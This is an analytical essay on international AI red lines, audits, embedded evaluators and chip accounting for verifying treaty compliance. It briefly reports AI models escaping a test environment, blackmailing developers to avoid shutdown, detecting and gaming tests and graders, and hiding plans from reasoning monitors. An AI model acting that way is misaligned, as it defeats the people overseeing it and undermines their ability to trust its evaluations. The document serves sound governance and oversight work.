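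A company can also change its own commitments. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a policy in 2023 that matched levels of capability with required safeguards. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the policy included a commitment to pause. The company rewrote the policy in February 2026. The current text, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), separates what Anthropic will do on its own from recommendations for the whole industry, which the company "cannot commit to following" unilaterally. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the least careful would set the pace. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, read the change as "basically giving up on hard commitments", though he preferred an open retreat to a silent one.

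Supporters of a treaty can cite this episode, since a rule for everyone would remove the problem of competition. But competition was only part of the company's explanation. Anthropic (2026) also found its pre-set capability levels "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. The company supported a long trial in a real laboratory, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models become available before such trials end. A treaty's inspectors would face the same difficulty, and they would probably know less about the models than the company does.

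### The lists on offer

The best-known early list came from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI 'Red Lines'* names Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Andrew Yao among the signatories of the statement that followed the meeting in Beijing on 10–11 March 2024. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) contains five prohibitions:

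- **Replication or improvement.** No AI system should be able to copy or improve itself, or create others of similar or greater ability, without explicit human approval and assistance.
- **Power seeking.** No AI system should take actions that unduly increase its power and influence.
- **Weapons.** No AI system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the conventions on biological and chemical weapons.
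- **Cyberattacks.** No AI system should be able to carry out, on its own, cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm.
- **Deception.** No AI system should be able to mislead its designers or regulators consistently about whether it might cross the other lines.

The ban on deception protects the inspections, since examiners could not trust their other findings about a model that could fool them. To enforce the red lines, the signatories proposed that governments register models and training runs above certain thresholds of compute or capability, and that an international audit of each country's rules decide its access to global markets. This proposal came eighteen months before the *Global Call* and had three of the four parts of the present design, but it relied on access to markets instead of control of chips. According to the organisers' own account, *Scientists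 Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, senior Chinese officials "expressed enthusiasm" when they met the scientists, though this did not commit them to anything. IDAIS's later *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* calls for developers to show their own governments that their systems will not cross such lines.

The *Global Call* has a longer list of examples, divided into uses and behaviours. The uses are nuclear command, autonomous weapons that kill without meaningful human control, mass surveillance and social scoring, systems that pass themselves off as human, sexual abuse material and hidden manipulation of children, and persuasion that surpasses human experts and targets whole populations. The behaviours are help with weapons of mass destruction, self-replication, systems that people cannot shut down, and the uncontrolled release of agents that can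 disrupt critical infrastructure. Several of these "behaviours" are capabilities, because the organisers define a behaviour as what a system can do.

After the launch, the organisers held six workshops in five countries, and report that the same six areas came up at each: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; offensive cyber capabilities; lethal autonomous weapons; mass manipulation; and children's safety. People who attend a campaign's workshops probably agree with one another more than governments do, but even their lists varied. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance* compares the six areas with the seven chosen at the Athens Roundtable, a conference on AI and law, where participants added autonomous control of critical infrastructure, and human rights and justice. Mass surveillance is among the *Global Call*'s examples but not among its six areas. Agreeing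 on an area also settles little, because two governments can both oppose "loss of control" and still disagree about every actual system.

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which verifies the ban on chemical weapons, has started from the opposite end, with evidence. In the OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a working group of fifteen experts recommended that the agency develop a list of signs by which national authorities could recognise misuse of AI. It suggested four candidates:

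- someone acquires or makes toxic chemicals, or new variants of them, without a legitimate context;
- a user of a platform that plans chemical syntheses makes unusual patterns of queries;
- a user hides behind an anonymised connection to make sensitive queries;
- someone rapidly develops new precursors, the ingredients of toxic chemicals.

The *Global Call*'s organisers suggest that such work could form the basis of new red lines. For now, these are only candidate warning signs for a prohibition that already exists, but they show that the sources of evidence are changing. Authorities have traditionally watched who buys chemicals and equipment, but a user can now design a molecule with AI and send the order to an automated laboratory without handling either. The useful traces are then in the logs of private companies, which an inspector has no automatic right to see.

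### Copying with permission

The *Global Call* gives the example of prohibiting systems "capable of replicating or significantly improving themselves without explicit human authorization". Companies normally run many copies of a model to serve their customers, so finding the same model on two thousand machines would not by itself show a violation. An inspector would have to find out who started each copy and whether a person had authorised it.

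A user may tell an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks with software tools, to finish a job by whatever means it needs. If the agent then starts ten copies of itself to save time, the user has arguably authorised them. A criminal who orders a stolen model to spread across the internet has explicitly authorised it, because the wording requires authorisation from a human, not from the lawful owner. People also cannot approve every step an agent takes. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on figures that Anthropic released, states that the company analysed more than a billion decisions its agents made in August 2026. An automatic monitor blocked about one in 47,000. A second monitor flags roughly 100,000 records each week, and human reviewers see about 50 of them. Authorisation at that scale has to be general, so it can cover almost anything.

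The words "capable of" cause a separate problem, because a system could break the rule without ever copying itself. An inspector would have to put the model in a closed environment with access to its own weights and spare computers, and see how far it got. A failure might only mean that the testers had not tried hard enough, and even a success might not show that the model was dangerous. In October 2024 Anthropic downgraded its threshold for autonomous replication to a "checkpoint" that prompts further study, because it no longer believed that the ability, at the level it had first chosen, called for stronger safeguards.

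*AI governance through global red lines* presents self-replication as one of the easier lines to define, since it involves identifiable actions and outcomes. But it is harder to define what counts as permission to copy a model. Negotiators could avoid most of this difficulty with a rule that nobody may start a copy of a frontier model outside a registered facility unless a named person has signed for it. Inspectors could compare the signatures with the facility's network records. They would still miss copies on undeclared machines, much as the IAEA's inspectors once missed undeclared plants.

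### Switching a system off

The "termination principle" in the *Global Call* would prohibit developing systems that people cannot terminate immediately if they lose meaningful control. An inspector can watch a drill in which the operator gives the command, the programs stop and the power consumption drops. But the drill takes place while the operator is still in control, whereas the principle concerns what happens after control is lost, perhaps because the model has placed a copy on someone else's computer. In that case the inspector would have to establish that no other copy exists anywhere, which is impossible if anyone can download the model's weights. Read literally, the principle might prohibit publishing the weights of any system that could escape control.

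An inspector could also test whether a model resists shutdown by giving it a task, letting it learn that someone is about to switch it off, and watching whether it interferes. In September 2026 the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, proposed a standard of this type when he told the Human Rights Council that AI that escapes its testing environment, or blackmails developers to avoid being turned off, is "too powerful" (Stanciuc 2026, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*). Investigators can establish afterwards whether an escape happened. Stanciuc reports that OpenAI confirmed one in July, when a model broke out of its test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Evaluations from more than one laboratory had also recorded blackmail, according to the same report. By Türk's standard, developers had already crossed the line. Whether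 OpenAI had also broken the termination principle depends on whether it could have stopped the model at once, and establishing that takes different evidence.

Good behaviour in a test proves less than bad behaviour. Anthropic declines to guarantee that it can always rule out sabotage by its models, because they may increasingly be able "to detect and manipulate testing". A model that accepts shutdown in a thousand tests may have known it was being watched, so an inspector can't conclude that it would also accept shutdown when unobserved.

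### AI that improves AI

The Beijing statement and the *Global Call* both restrict AI that improves itself, but the Beijing statement requires human "approval and assistance", whereas the *Global Call* requires only authorisation. If a chief executive ordered an AI system to build its successor and no human helped, the company would break the Beijing rule but comply with the *Global Call*.

No leading company is known to have gone that far, but the work has moved quickly in that direction. IT之家 reports that Claude led about 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. "Led" means that the AI does most of a task from a general instruction while people supervise. Claude was at least a collaborator in over 90 per cent of the work, but it did none of the measured work entirely alone. The company crossed neither line because people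 still approved and supervised the work, and this would hold even if the share led by Claude rose to 99 per cent.

Anthropic calculated this percentage from about 15,000 tasks, which it drew from its internal records of July 2026 and sorted into a tree of 542 categories. Claude then investigated how people and AI carried out each type of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the level of automation. If a treaty capped this percentage, the agency would be relying on the product under inspection to grade itself, and a company could lower its score by having an employee click "approve" more often.

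People fear that AI research will speed itself up until nobody can control it, so the more relevant measure is speed. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that only evidence from inside the companies can reveal this effect, not public benchmarks. Anthropic has tried to define a threshold, which it would consider crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress ran at double its earlier pace for reasons that plausibly include automation. It clarified the definition in April 2026 and revised it in July, to specify that the threshold would not be met if AI sped up research a great deal while other factors slowed it down equally. The company concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

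To apply any such rule, an inspector would have to compare the company's progress with the progress it would have made without AI, which nobody can observe. According to Webull, a trading platform that carries financial news, Anthropic wrote in its August 2026 risk report that it did not yet believe AI had doubled the speed of its research. It was less confident of this than before, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in the models. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, did not resolve the matter either, despite unusually deep access to the company. According to its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), much of the evidence that Anthropic later redacted had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations remained very uncertain how to put it together. An agency facing an unwilling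 government has little chance of settling a question that a cooperative company and a well-informed examiner cannot.

### Why drafters fall back on compute

An inspector can check a compute threshold from a data centre's records, without judging what a person meant to authorise or imagining how a laboratory would work without AI. Scher and colleagues' draft relies on this advantage. It also bans activities that "materially advance" towards superintelligence, a phrase as vague as anything in the Beijing statement, so the draft would be unusable without its numerical limits.

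Compute can also determine when developers must test their models. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) starts with a general rule that developers must regularly test their leading models for risks to international security. It makes the rule checkable by requiring a test each time training compute or benchmark performance rises by a set amount.

If the red line is itself a threshold, it can catch harmless models and miss dangerous ones. A very large model that only forecasts the weather could exceed the limit without threatening anyone. The OPCW experts describe a widely cited study in which researchers changed the settings of a commercial drug-discovery model, and it generated tens of thousands of molecules with very high predicted toxicity, some related to known chemical weapons. Specialised models of that sort are so small that they fall far below all the proposed thresholds.

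A single total for training compute also misses what happens to a model later. Developers improve finished models by post-training, which often needs little compute compared with the original run. For this reason, Anthropic required a new assessment after six months of accumulated post-training improvements, even if the underlying model had not grown. Developers can also spend more compute when the model runs, by letting it reason for longer or having many copies work on one problem. This lets the system solve harder problems without changing its weights or its training total. And a developer can train a small model on the answers of a large one, a method called distillation, in which the small model's total leaves out the compute used to train the large one.

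### How a fixed threshold loses its grip

Falling compute requirements do the most lasting damage to a threshold. Suppose that a treaty signed at the end of 2026 bans training above 10²⁶ FLOP, the least compute that can then produce some dangerous capability, and that better methods cut the compute needed for that capability by two-thirds each year. Anthropic's July 2026 policy uses this rate as an illustration, and it matches the estimate that Scher and colleagues cite. The last column shows how long the training would take the company in the invented case, with its 500 H100s again running at half their rated speed.

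| End of year | Compute needed for the capability | Share of the legal limit | Time on 500 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 10²⁶ FLOP | 100% | 12.8 years |
| 2027 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 33% | 4.3 years |
| 2028 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 11% | 17 months |
| 2029 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 4% | under 6 months |

Three years after signature, a medium-sized company could legally use chips it already owned to build what the treaty was meant to prevent. The largest developers would also have gained, because a run of exactly 10²⁶ FLOP in 2029 would have 27 times the effective compute of the same run in 2026.

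The result depends heavily on the assumed rate. If efficiency only doubled each year, the same fall would take nearly five years. If AI accelerated research, it could take far less. Anthropic's illustration of normal progress combines three times as much compute with three times the efficiency, for a ninefold gain in a year. Progress at double the pace would pack two such years into one and give 9 × 9 = 81. If the supply of compute still only tripled, better methods would have to provide the remaining factor:

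81 ÷ 3 = 27

The treaty would then reach the bottom row of the table by the end of 2027. So AI that improves AI would make a compute threshold obsolete faster than any other development, and it would also be the hardest for inspectors to measure.

### Agreeing first and defining later

If a prohibition is vague, a government can protect its own company by insisting that an improvement was not "significant" or an increase in power not "undue", or harm a rival by applying the same words to ordinary software. *AI governance through global red lines* discusses this problem for power seeking, which might include giving a persuasive answer or obtaining more computing power for a harmless task. The article tentatively defines power seeking as an action that leaves the system with "a substantially greater capability to achieve goals in future". An agent that installs a useful program might meet that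 definition, and "substantially" is still open to argument.

The article's remedy is to define what is clearly acceptable and what is clearly not, then narrow the grey area between them case by case. Governments have written rules this precise before. Scher and colleagues quote the treaty ban on blinding laser weapons, which covers lasers "specifically designed" to blind people permanently. That wording works because designers build a weapon for a particular purpose, but a developer trains a general-purpose model for no single purpose and may discover a dangerous ability only afterwards. Scher and colleagues want their own agreement to prevent even the accidental creation of superintelligence, so it cannot depend on the developer's intent.

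The *Global Call*'s organisers reply that governments can agree on the principle first and settle the exact definitions later. Nuclear history partly supports them, since exporting states drew up their trigger list only after the Non-Proliferation Treaty was in force. They could do so because everyone already knew how to weigh plutonium. With AI, governments would also be postponing the decision on how to measure, and Anthropic's experience with biology suggests that each new generation of models can widen the grey area faster than studies narrow it.

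The delay matters more because the Beijing scientists would require developers to show that their systems will not cross the lines. *AI governance through global red lines* says of the makers of today's language models that "probably they cannot", and that developers who fail should redesign their systems, as the builder of a nuclear plant would have to. If that is right, a short list of prohibitions that sounds compatible with continued innovation could halt the release of most leading models from the day it took effect. A government that signed expecting its companies to carry on as before would feel deceived.

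A treaty that postpones its definitions must therefore specify who will write them, what majority must approve them, and what rule applies until then. If approval must be unanimous, a state whose companies are close to a capability can block any definition that would cover them. A compute threshold is the obvious interim rule, but at the rate in the table, negotiators would have two or three years to replace it.

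## What an AI agency would audit and certify

Once governments have agreed on the wording of a red line, an AI agency still has to decide what to check against it: a model, the company that trained it, the data centre where it was trained, or the country whose laws apply to all of them. The proposals differ on this, and loose vocabulary makes the differences easy to overlook. An evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do. An inspection is a site visit to check whether equipment and records match what the owner declared. An audit is an independent examination of a developer, model or data centre against a stated standard, and it may include both evaluations and inspections. The last step is certification, which *AI Certification* (2021) defines as the attestation that a product, process, person or organisation meets specified criteria. An audit report can contain many reservations,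 but a certificate is either granted or refused, so a chip exporter can act on it without reading the report.

### Projects or countries

The International AI Agency that Belfield proposes would have the IAEA's three tasks. It would write safety standards for frontier AI, monitor and inspect those who develop it, and promote research and shared access to the benefits. It would examine "projects", meaning companies and facilities such as large clusters. Belfield expects it to grow out of existing cooperation in five phases:

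1. National AI safety institutes test the generation of models that followed GPT-4.
2. The institutes build secure ways to share results and test models together.
3. Governments use the regular AI summits to turn the institutes' practices into common safeguards.
4. Monitoring begins, at first by comparing what companies publish with what they promised, and later with remote checks on their computers.
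5. Auditors visit the largest data centres to see whether anyone has tampered with the monitoring features on the chips.

The first phase was due in 2025. Only the last phase resembles an IAEA inspection, and Belfield treats it as a long-term goal because the IAEA took more than a decade after its founding to agree on its model rules for inspections.

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries and leave companies to national regulators. The paper takes the idea from the International Civil Aviation Organization, the International Maritime Organization and the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering. According to *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), these bodies monitor whether countries adopt the recommended rules and, in some cases,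 whether they enforce them. National authorities inspect individual aircraft, ships and banks.

A certificate from this organisation would matter because its members would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries. They could also refuse to sell those countries chips. Trager and colleagues suggest making such bans a condition of certification, so a country that kept trading with an uncertified one would lose its own certificate. In most sanctions regimes, each government is tempted to leave enforcement to the others. Under this rule, governments could avoid enforcing the bans only by acting together.

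An agency that certifies countries can miss violations by the developers within them. Suppose a certified country has four frontier developers and a regulator with enough staff to examine one of them thoroughly each year, chosen at random. A developer with a secret training programme has a 75 per cent chance of avoiding examination in the first year and a 42 per cent chance of avoiding it for three years (0.75³). An international reviewer who checked that the law was sound, the regulator had a budget and the yearly audit took place would find no problem.

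Trager and colleagues cover only civilian AI and exclude systems built under a government's direct authority for military or intelligence purposes, because they expect arms control to take longer. A government could therefore move a training run to its defence ministry and keep its certificate. The most widely accepted red line, that no AI system should decide whether to launch nuclear weapons, would also fall outside the organisation's work.

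An agency that audits individual projects would catch more cheating by known developers than one that certifies countries, but it has to start from the training runs and data centres it knows about. It could also pass every company it audits in a country whose law does not require new developers to announce themselves. If one developer of four cheats, withdrawing the country's certificate also punishes the other three, whereas an agency that certifies projects can penalise only the offender. Belfield would nevertheless make chip imports depend on a finding about the whole country, so someone would have to decide how many failed audits make a country non-compliant. Belfield regards the two designs as points on a spectrum, and Trager and colleagues would let their organisation monitor companies directly for governments that lack a capable regulator.

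| Design | What the verdict covers | Who examines developers | What can escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belfield | Companies and data centres | The agency, alongside national regulators | Runs and sites that nobody declared |
| Trager and colleagues | A country's rules and their enforcement | National regulators | A cheating company under a good law; military AI |
| Scholefield and colleagues | A model, and its developer's security and management | AI safety institutes and private auditors | Dangers that the tests do not reveal |
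| Scher and colleagues | A single training run | American and Chinese inspectors | Runs on clusters too small to declare |

### An audit from notice to release

Belfield describes an audit as a set of duties that national regulators would introduce one by one and the agency would later harmonise. First, developers would have to notify the regulator before starting a training run above the compute threshold. Regulators could later require them to get permission, as they already do for rocket launches and certain high-risk biological experiments. This would affect few companies, because in 2024 only a handful could carry out such runs, and each did so once or twice a year.

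Along with the notice, the developer submits a safety case, a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe. Nuclear plant operators have to write them too. The developer sets out the capabilities and risks it expects, its security measures and its testing plan, and independent assessors respond. Because the forecast of capabilities may be wrong, a useful safety case would need conditions, such as stopping training if a copy of the model saved halfway through passes an agreed test of biological knowledge.

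Outside reviewers already examine such documents. In March 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's assessment of the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6 (METR, 2026). The reviewers read the full text, including passages withheld from the public, and judged the scope of the redactions and whether Anthropic's reasons for them were convincing.

The agency would next check security, because later decisions about a model don't matter once someone has stolen its weights. The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, has defined five levels of protection. A company at the third level could probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees, while the fifth is meant to withstand the most capable states. In 2024, according to Belfield, no AI company had reached the third level. An auditor can check compliance with security rules without resolving any scientific dispute. If a company's published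 policy requires a certain level of security for a certain class of model, the auditor only has to establish whether those protections were in place when the company trained the model.

The auditors then test the model during and after training. Testing during training may reveal a danger early, while it is still easy to stop. The auditors need copies of the model from several stages. For a red line on capability, they also need a version that has not been trained to refuse, since otherwise they would measure the model's refusals rather than what it can do. Belfield expects that they may need the weights themselves. Reports on how the data centre is used help show that the developer is not running a second, undeclared project.

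The regulator then decides whether the company may release the model. If the tests do not show that the model is acceptably safe, the regulator can demand more tests, stronger safeguards or further training on different data. After release, the regulator watches for unexpected uses and abilities.

A decision at release may come too late. Developers use new models in their own research before they sell them, and a model that can write code on the company's systems could already do damage there. It could also help build its successor without ever being released to the public. An agency worried about loss of control would also have to make a decision earlier, before the developer gives a new model access to its internal systems.

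### Why companies and governments guard their secrets

Auditors can do all this only if they see things that companies normally hide. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, such as how much compute the company uses and how it trains its models. Its answer is to show this information to evaluators, who publish their reasoned conclusions. Anthropic wants these evaluators to have expertise, including an understanding of how tests go wrong, and to be independent, which excludes anyone who owns shares in the company or depends on it financially.

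Attackers also target evaluators. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys to public AI models in March 2026 and used a substantial amount of credit. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection that METR had left exposed by mistake. They failed, and METR believes that neither group obtained anything sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security. Its staff already sort information into six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a code name (METR, 2026). An international agency would hold the secrets of every leading developer, which would make it a more attractive target than any single developer.

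Governments also worry that an inspector may work for a rival state. Trager and colleagues warn that states might use a monitoring body to obtain the technology of leading laboratories, which is one reason they want national regulators to deal with the companies. Belfield recalls that the American pharmaceutical industry lobbied in the 1990s against a verification protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention because it feared for its trade secrets. To avoid a similar defeat, inspectors in data centres might examine only randomly chosen chips or racks, to confirm that the remote monitoring still works. This would protect secrets by keeping inspectors away from the model, but they would learn nothing about whether it could help someone make a pathogen.

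### Evaluators inside the companies

In December 2026, the closest thing to an agency audit was private agreements between two American companies and a few research organisations. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", and Sam Altman soon made a similar promise for OpenAI.

Anthropic announced in October that a team from METR had started work. The Ukrainian news report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) gives the terms. Six METR staff have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with them as they would with colleagues. METR publishes its own assessments, which Anthropic cannot veto. Anthropic can require redactions only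 in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, but may not reveal the removed material.

METR's earlier work had weaker terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report, and the company could have vetoed publication or redacted any part, though it redacted nothing. On 5 November, METR published a study of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. That study drew on much deeper access, but Anthropic could redact any non-public information, a wider right than the one it had described in October. METR reports that the company removed most of the evidence METR's staff had found most informative, to avoid helping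 other developers. METR could disclose whether its findings depended on the missing material, but it found some of the redactions hard to describe without revealing their content.

The same study shows how much an auditor gains from seeing the private documents. In its public risk report of August, Anthropic put the speed-up from AI below the doubling that its early-warning threshold specifies. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the company gave a central estimate just below two in the private version and considered it more likely too high than too low, but also considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found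 it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Someone with only the public report would have thought it settled that the speed-up was below the threshold. Governments in a treaty would likewise depend on the auditors if the agency could share its conclusions but not its evidence.

OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names them as Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, and sets rules for their scope, working environment, disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. The assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Two months earlier, the company had published seven principles for outside assessors. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that one of them gives the company time to fix problems before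 the findings come out. Such a delay is sensible when assessors find a security hole, but less so when they find that the company has broken a rule.

The work at OpenAI is narrower than at Anthropic. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's own tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking (earning a high score without doing what the task was meant to measure). According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its staff will spend four months looking for models' attempts to subvert human control, under "scoped rules of access". They have the right to explain publicly what limited their work. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the programme as much more restrictive than what Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had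 promised. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but agreed that OpenAI had not kept Altman's promise.

OpenAI says the programme fulfils a different commitment, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. This is plausible, as Mowshowitz concedes, because the accord commits companies to less. In this voluntary agreement of September 2026, companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. On 3 December, Reuters reported that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month. The minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until a month later, on 31 January 2027, so the first auditors may have to agree with their clients on what to measure.

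An evaluator that a company invites has limited power over it. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could revoke any authority it has. METR has also disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, which Gyges thinks would disqualify a financial auditor. Anthropic likens its arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but a bank cannot dismiss its examiners. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* explains that METR needs good relations with companies, so it let participants withdraw silently and contested redactions only when it had strong reasons. Inspectors with a legal right of entry would depend less on companies' goodwill.

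Governments have built something closer to a public inspectorate, though without powers over one another's companies. In 2024 ten countries and the European Union agreed to form an international network of AI safety institutes. The British and American institutes went further and planned to exchange staff and run at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model, which avoided the need to share secrets. Belfield thinks the network could grow into an international agency, because a testing procedure that several institutes adopt is already a standard in practice. But the institutes have not yet shown that they could test unreleased models from each other's countries, which is the work a treaty would most need them to do.

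### What a clean result is worth

Even a well-run audit with full access faces the objection that tests cannot show a dangerous capability or aim to be absent. Part of the problem is statistical. Suppose that auditors put a model through 1,000 varied situations and it never misbehaves. If its true rate of misbehaviour were 0.3 per cent, it would still have had about a 5 per cent chance of a clean record:

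(1 − 0.003)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

The auditors can therefore be fairly confident only that the rate is below 0.3 per cent. At that rate, a model that answers ten million requests a day would produce 30,000 incidents a day. More tests would lower the limit but never bring it to zero.

The calculation also assumes that the model behaves in the tests as it does elsewhere. Joint research by Apollo Research and OpenAI has shown that models' awareness of being tested affects their behaviour, and that reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores a model's outputs and training favours those with high scores, can teach a model to please the grader. The researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one training run and taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers another. The later versions more often did what the grader wanted. An auditor is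 also a kind of grader, so a model with this tendency could do well in audits and behave differently in ordinary use, and even a million clean tests would then be little evidence of how it behaves outside them.

Monitoring a model at work avoids some of this, because the tasks are real. Many monitors read the reasoning a model writes before it acts, but they can miss a plan the model never writes down. One aim of Apollo's work at OpenAI is to find out whether reasoning relevant to subversion would be detectable.

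Tests of capability are somewhat more reassuring than tests of aims. Scholefield and colleagues cite the researcher Luca Righetti's argument that a model that fails a test for a dangerous capability is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous, since answering questions about biology is easier than making a weapon. Righetti would like tests whose results would convince anyone, such as a randomised trial of whether a model helps non-experts with the real task. But a failed test is reassuring only if the model made a full attempt and the testers prompted it in the right way, since rewording a prompt can change a model's score considerably.

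Auditors therefore have much firmer grounds for refusing a certificate than for granting one. If a model guides a tester through a forbidden task, they know it can do so. When the results are less clear, the outcome depends on who bears the burden of proof. METR thought Anthropic had plausibly crossed its own threshold. On that evidence, the company would fail if developers had to prove compliance, but pass if the agency had to prove a breach. A treaty has to specify in advance which rule applies, or governments will argue for whichever suits their companies.

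The agency could also limit its certificates to the developer's conduct and make no claims about the model. Auditors can establish whether a developer gave notice, reached the required level of security, ran the agreed tests at the agreed stages, let them into its offices and stopped when a result required it. The certificate would cover only these facts and have an expiry date. Exporters could reasonably require such a certificate before selling chips, provided that nobody mistook it for proof that the model was safe.

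## Checking compliance by accounting for AI chips

A certificate for good conduct covers only the training runs that the auditors know about. A developer could pass every audit and train a second model in a building it never disclosed. To rule that out, the agency would have to account for the chips, an approach researchers call compute accounting. If the agency knows about every large group of AI chips, and permitted work fills all their working time, no computing power remains for a forbidden run. Chips are easier to account for than electricity, which has too many other uses, or algorithms, which take up almost no physical space.

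*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, which Mauricio Baker of the RAND Corporation wrote with four colleagues, divides the work into four tasks. The agency has to confirm that:

- developers really did the work they declared;
- this work was permitted, for instance by testing the resulting model;
- nobody did other, undeclared work on the same chips;
- nobody has a large group of chips that the agency does not know about.

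A government that wanted to cheat would use the method the agency is worst at detecting. If inspectors caught 95 per cent of false declarations but only 20 per cent of hidden data centres, the government would hide a data centre and face about a 20 per cent risk of discovery.

### How many chips a forbidden run needs

An H100 that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, about 40 per cent of its rated speed, completes 3.5 × 10¹⁹ in a day. The number of chip-days in a training run follows directly:

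10²⁴ ÷ (3.5 × 10¹⁹) ≈ 29,000 chip-days

10²⁶ ÷ (3.5 × 10¹⁹) ≈ 2.9 million chip-days

Dividing these totals by the number of chips gives the length of the run.

| H100s working together | Run of 10²⁴ FLOP | Run of 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 years | 495 years |
| 100 | 289 days | 79 years |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 8 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 289 days |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 29 days |

Scher and colleagues get two years for 16 chips to perform 10²⁴ FLOP because they assume each chip does about two and a half times as many useful operations per second.

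If a treaty required owners to register every cluster of 1,000 chips or more, someone with 999 unregistered chips would need eight years for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, and the chips would be obsolete long before it finished. The register would therefore cover practically every run of that size. But the same 999 chips could finish a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in a month. To make the smaller run take five years, the treaty would have to require owners to register every cluster of more than 16 chips, and 16 chips fit in two servers.

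The minimum size at which a cluster must be registered depends on how long a secret run negotiators are prepared to risk. If no unregistered cluster should be able to reach the compute limit within a year, the minimum is about 7,900 chips for a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP and 79 for a limit of 10²⁴. The limit therefore determines whether the agency has to look for large industrial buildings or a few server racks.

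The threshold also determines how precise the accounts must be. A registered data centre with 10,000 chips has 3.65 million chip-days a year. If its owner can show that 95 per cent of them went to permitted work, about 180,000 remain unexplained. These are the counterpart of "material unaccounted for" in a plutonium plant. They are enough for six training runs of 10²⁴ FLOP, but only a sixteenth of one run of 10²⁶ FLOP.

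### Registers and location checks

A chip register would list the serial number, owner and location of every AI chip from the factory onwards. New chips would be easier to track than existing ones because, besides the bottleneck at TSMC, only three companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that governments could track all new production, and could halt it at any factory they could not track. The agency would then have to find the existing stock only once, when the treaty took effect.

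According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Further work would probably trace most of the rest, leaving around a million unaccounted for. However, knowing who owns a chip is not enough to know which building it is in, and the data centres that Epoch AI has identified hold only 15 per cent of the chips.

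Smuggled chips are even harder to find. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 equivalents reached China by the end of 2025 in violation of American export controls. The median estimate, 660,000, is about a third of China's total computing power. If one owner gathered one per cent of that number, 6,600, in one place, the cluster could complete a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP in less than five days and one of 10²⁶ FLOP in about 14 months.

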